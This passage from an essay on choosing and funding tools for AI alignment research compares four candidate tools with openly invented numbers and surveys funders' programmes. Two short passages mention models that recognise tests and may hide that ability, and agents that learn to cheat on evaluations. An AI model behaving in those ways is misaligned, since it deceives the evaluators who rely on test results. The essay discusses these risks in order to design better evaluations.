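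Forethought's criteria and Hobbhahn's approach can lead to different choices. Suppose a team can build either a tool that writes test questions about honesty or one that measures whether a model knows it's being tested. The question writer easily meets Forethought's criteria, because researchers need new questions for every model, the input is a description of the behaviour, and language models have been able to write such questions for years. Hobbhahn would start with the measurement tool, because nobody can trust the answers to the honesty questions without it. But it's unclear what that tool's output should be, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

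The team can often find a part of the earlier problem that meets Forethought's criteria. For example, it could mix 500 transcripts of real use with 500 from tests, ask the model to tell them apart, and have a program count the correct answers. If the model gets 90% right, the honesty questions need work before anyone generates thousands more. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may be hiding its ability. Researchers would also need another way to find out whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

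Hobbhahn's rule is better for choosing the problem, and Forethought's criteria are better for choosing which part of it to automate. If no part meets them, a team should do the research by hand for now.

### Four candidates compared

Suppose a funder has to choose between four tools:

- a shared set of alignment evaluations, some of which stay hidden from the people and agents who use it
- an assistant that searches and summarises the alignment literature
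- an archive of working notes and failed experiments
- a forecasting assistant for people who work on strategy

By the break-even formula, a tool's net gain in person-months is:

net gain = N × (U − 1) × L − C

In the table, N is users, U is uplift, L is lead and C is cost, including upkeep. All the numbers are invented, and so are the ratings for spillover and checkability.

| | Evaluation set | Literature assistant | Archive | Forecasting assistant |
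|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60–100 | 200–400 | 20–60 | 20–50 |
| Uplift | 1.04–1.12 | 1.01–1.03 | 1.01–1.05 | 1.02–1.10 |
| Lead (months) | 9–15 | 1–4 | 12–36 | 1–6 |
| Cost (person-months) | 30–50 | 6–12 | 8–20 | 6–18 |
| Gain at midpoints | 77 | 15 | 29 | 7 |
| **Net gain at midpoints** | **+37** | **+6** | **+15** | **−5** |
| Net gain, worst to best case | −28 to +150 | −10 to +42 | −18 to +100 | −18 to +24 |
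| Spillover | Low to medium | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Checkability | Good | Good | Poor | Good for accuracy, poor for decisions |

With each input at the midpoint of its range, the evaluation set ranks first, with a net gain of 80 × 0.08 × 12 − 40 = 36.8 person-months. If its uplift is below about 1.057 instead of 1.08, the archive ranks higher. At an uplift of 1.04, the evaluation set's net gain falls to about −2 person-months, below both the archive and the literature assistant. Moving any other single input to either end of its range leaves the evaluation set in first place.

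The ranking also depends on the budget. The archive returns 2.1 person-months for each one spent, compared with 1.9 for the evaluation set. A funder with 20 person-months can't cover the whole evaluation set, so it should choose the archive or fund evaluations of a single failure. With 54 person-months, it can fund both the archive and the whole evaluation set.

Some benefits don't fit the formula well. One of Wentworth's readers recalled that developing infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical approach to decisions under deep uncertainty, had involved deriving a lot of mathematics that already existed in the theory of imprecise probability. A literature assistant that recognised the same idea under another name might do nothing for most users in a given year but save one of them six months, which alone would double its net gain. Commercial assistants may not be good at this, so a specialised version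 could also stay ahead of them for longer.

The forecasting assistant ranks last because it saves few hours, but its purpose is to improve decisions. If its forecasts led a foundation to stop one useless project that would have occupied five people for four more months, it would save another 20 person-months, and its total would match the archive's. A funder who expects this should be able to name the decision the forecasts might change.

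Spillover matters most for the literature assistant, because capability researchers also read papers. The assistant's small net gain for safety could easily become a loss. The archive is less of a concern if only safety teams can open it, but then it has fewer users.

### How funders have chosen

Funders weigh many of the same considerations, usually without quantifying them. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) offered about $8–10 million in total for AI that improves forecasting and reasoning, and expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million and last six months to two years. The main criteria were how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could improve important decisions. Applicants did better if they had relevant experience, could explain their advantage over existing approaches, and could show that decision-makers wanted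 the tool.

Coefficient Giving also considered what companies would do anyway. It expected them to stop their models from inventing academic papers and court cases, because customers notice. It expected less progress on subtle biases and pointed out that mild flattery may even please customers.

It acknowledged that the projects might have spillover effects, by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It thought the benefits would probably outweigh these effects, partly because the grants were modest and supported particular uses of AI instead of better models. The second reason is more convincing, since a small grant limits the benefit as well as the harm.

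The call closed in early February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. A team whose tool needs years of upkeep should therefore plan for the possibility that its funder will change direction. More money has been available for direct research. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published in 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research in five months, four to five times the budget for forecasting and reasoning.

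Foresight has changed direction too. Earlier grants went to an open-source forecasting bot, a short project to automate parts of safety research, and a language model that estimates whether scientific findings will replicate. In 2025, its *Request for Proposals* invited tools that automate alignment research, interpretability and the creation of benchmarks. It also covered ways to collect and share working notes, similar to the archive in the table. Grants typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, from a total of $4.5–5.5 million a year.

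Foresight's 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, focuses on locally owned computing power, coordination and AI-driven science, with typical grants of $30,000–100,000. Foresight favours applicants who use AI in place of a large team and can deliver something within one to three years. Under *Coordination and accountability*, it asks for tools that help groups deliberate and decide, but warns that easier cooperation also makes collusion easier and wants proposals to address both.

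Foresight now requires grantees to publish their code, data and outputs. That would help other safety teams reuse a literature assistant or a forecasting bot, but it could ruin an evaluation set that depends on hidden tests. Its builders would need an exception or a different funder.

Other programmes fund people or prototypes before committing to a large project. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000–50,000 for twelve weeks of work on tools for understanding complex situations and coordinating. Fellows built prototypes and could present them to funders at the end. According to a reply in Forethought's newsletter, several projects are continuing, some with the foundation's support.

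In 2026 the same foundation ran a competition for ways of using AI to build reliable collections of knowledge, with prizes of $5,000–50,000. FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* set three test cases: the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The COVID-19 case is a severe test because six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence had produced answers spanning 23 orders of magnitude. FLF wanted methods that help people reason about a case, apply to other cases, improve as AI improves, and let one team build on another's work. It also hoped to use the results in its own strategy, so the builders had at least one likely user from the start.

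The competition's *Judging Criteria* favoured entries that were meaningfully better than an ordinary AI research product or a top-quality investigation with Claude Code. Every funder should use this criterion, because comparing a tool with work done without AI would credit the tool for what the model can already do. FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards on 1 October. The awards show that the judges were impressed, but it will take longer to find out whether the winning methods improve anyone's decisions.

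Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that building such tools has become much cheaper for people with good ideas. A funder can therefore ask for a working prototype and the opinions of a few named users before making a large grant. EA Funds, which is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, says its new Transformative AI Fund will support early-stage work, move fast and tolerate failure. That approach suits prototypes, as long as someone also keeps paying to maintain the few that work.

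### What to measure after launch

The uplift of 1.08 in the table would be very hard to measure directly. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the time researchers take on similar tasks typically varies by a factor of two in either direction. A trial would need about 2,500 tasks, half of them done with the tool, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% gain in speed at the usual 5% significance level. If the tool halves the time for one step, a trial of that step would need fewer than 40 tasks.

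The team should therefore measure how much time a tool saves on the step it helps with, then calculate the overall uplift from that. If researchers spend 15% of their time building their own tests and the shared evaluations halve this, the uplift is 1/(1 − 0.075) = 1.08. To rank above the archive, the evaluations have to save at least 36% of the time spent on that step. A small pilot could show whether they save much more or much less than that, so it is worth running before paying for the full set.

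This calculation could be wrong if the tool creates work elsewhere. Researchers may save a day building a test, then spend a day finding out why it gave a strange result. The team should also record how long it takes to get from a question to a result that colleagues trust, and how many serious mistakes they find later. For the archive, it could count how often someone cancels or changes a planned experiment after reading about a failed one, which would be much more informative than the number of searches.

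Users' opinions are a poor measure of small gains, but they can expose exaggerated claims. The reader who disputed Wentworth's factor of ten suggested asking people who say a tool triples their output whether they would get more done in three hours with it or nine hours without it. The reader couldn't think of any product that clearly passed this test.

### When to stop

The team should repeat the comparison whenever a better general model comes out, giving one group the tool and the other only the new model. If the evaluation set has 80 users and two people maintain it full-time, then to be worth maintaining it has to keep making its users at least 2.5% more productive than the best alternative would. If only 20 people use it, the figure rises to 10%. The 40 person-months it took to build don't matter to this decision, because the team can't get them back.

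Funders can set some conditions for further funding in advance. In Hobbhahn's sketch of a $2.5 million organisation, the last $400,000 pays for a series of runs, each costing about twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If the results improve predictably as spending rises, the funder pays for larger runs. Otherwise, it closes the organisation or tries again with a similar budget. Agents that have learned to cheat could also improve smoothly with more computing, so the funder should check their results on hidden tests before providing more money.

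Smaller projects can use simpler conditions. A builder should stop or change the tool if the first few users go back to their old methods once nobody is watching. The builder should also retire an evaluation if its hidden questions leak, and cut back access to a tool if capability teams are its main users. When a project ends, the team should pass on its tests and data and publish why it ended, so that the next applicant doesn't build the same thing.
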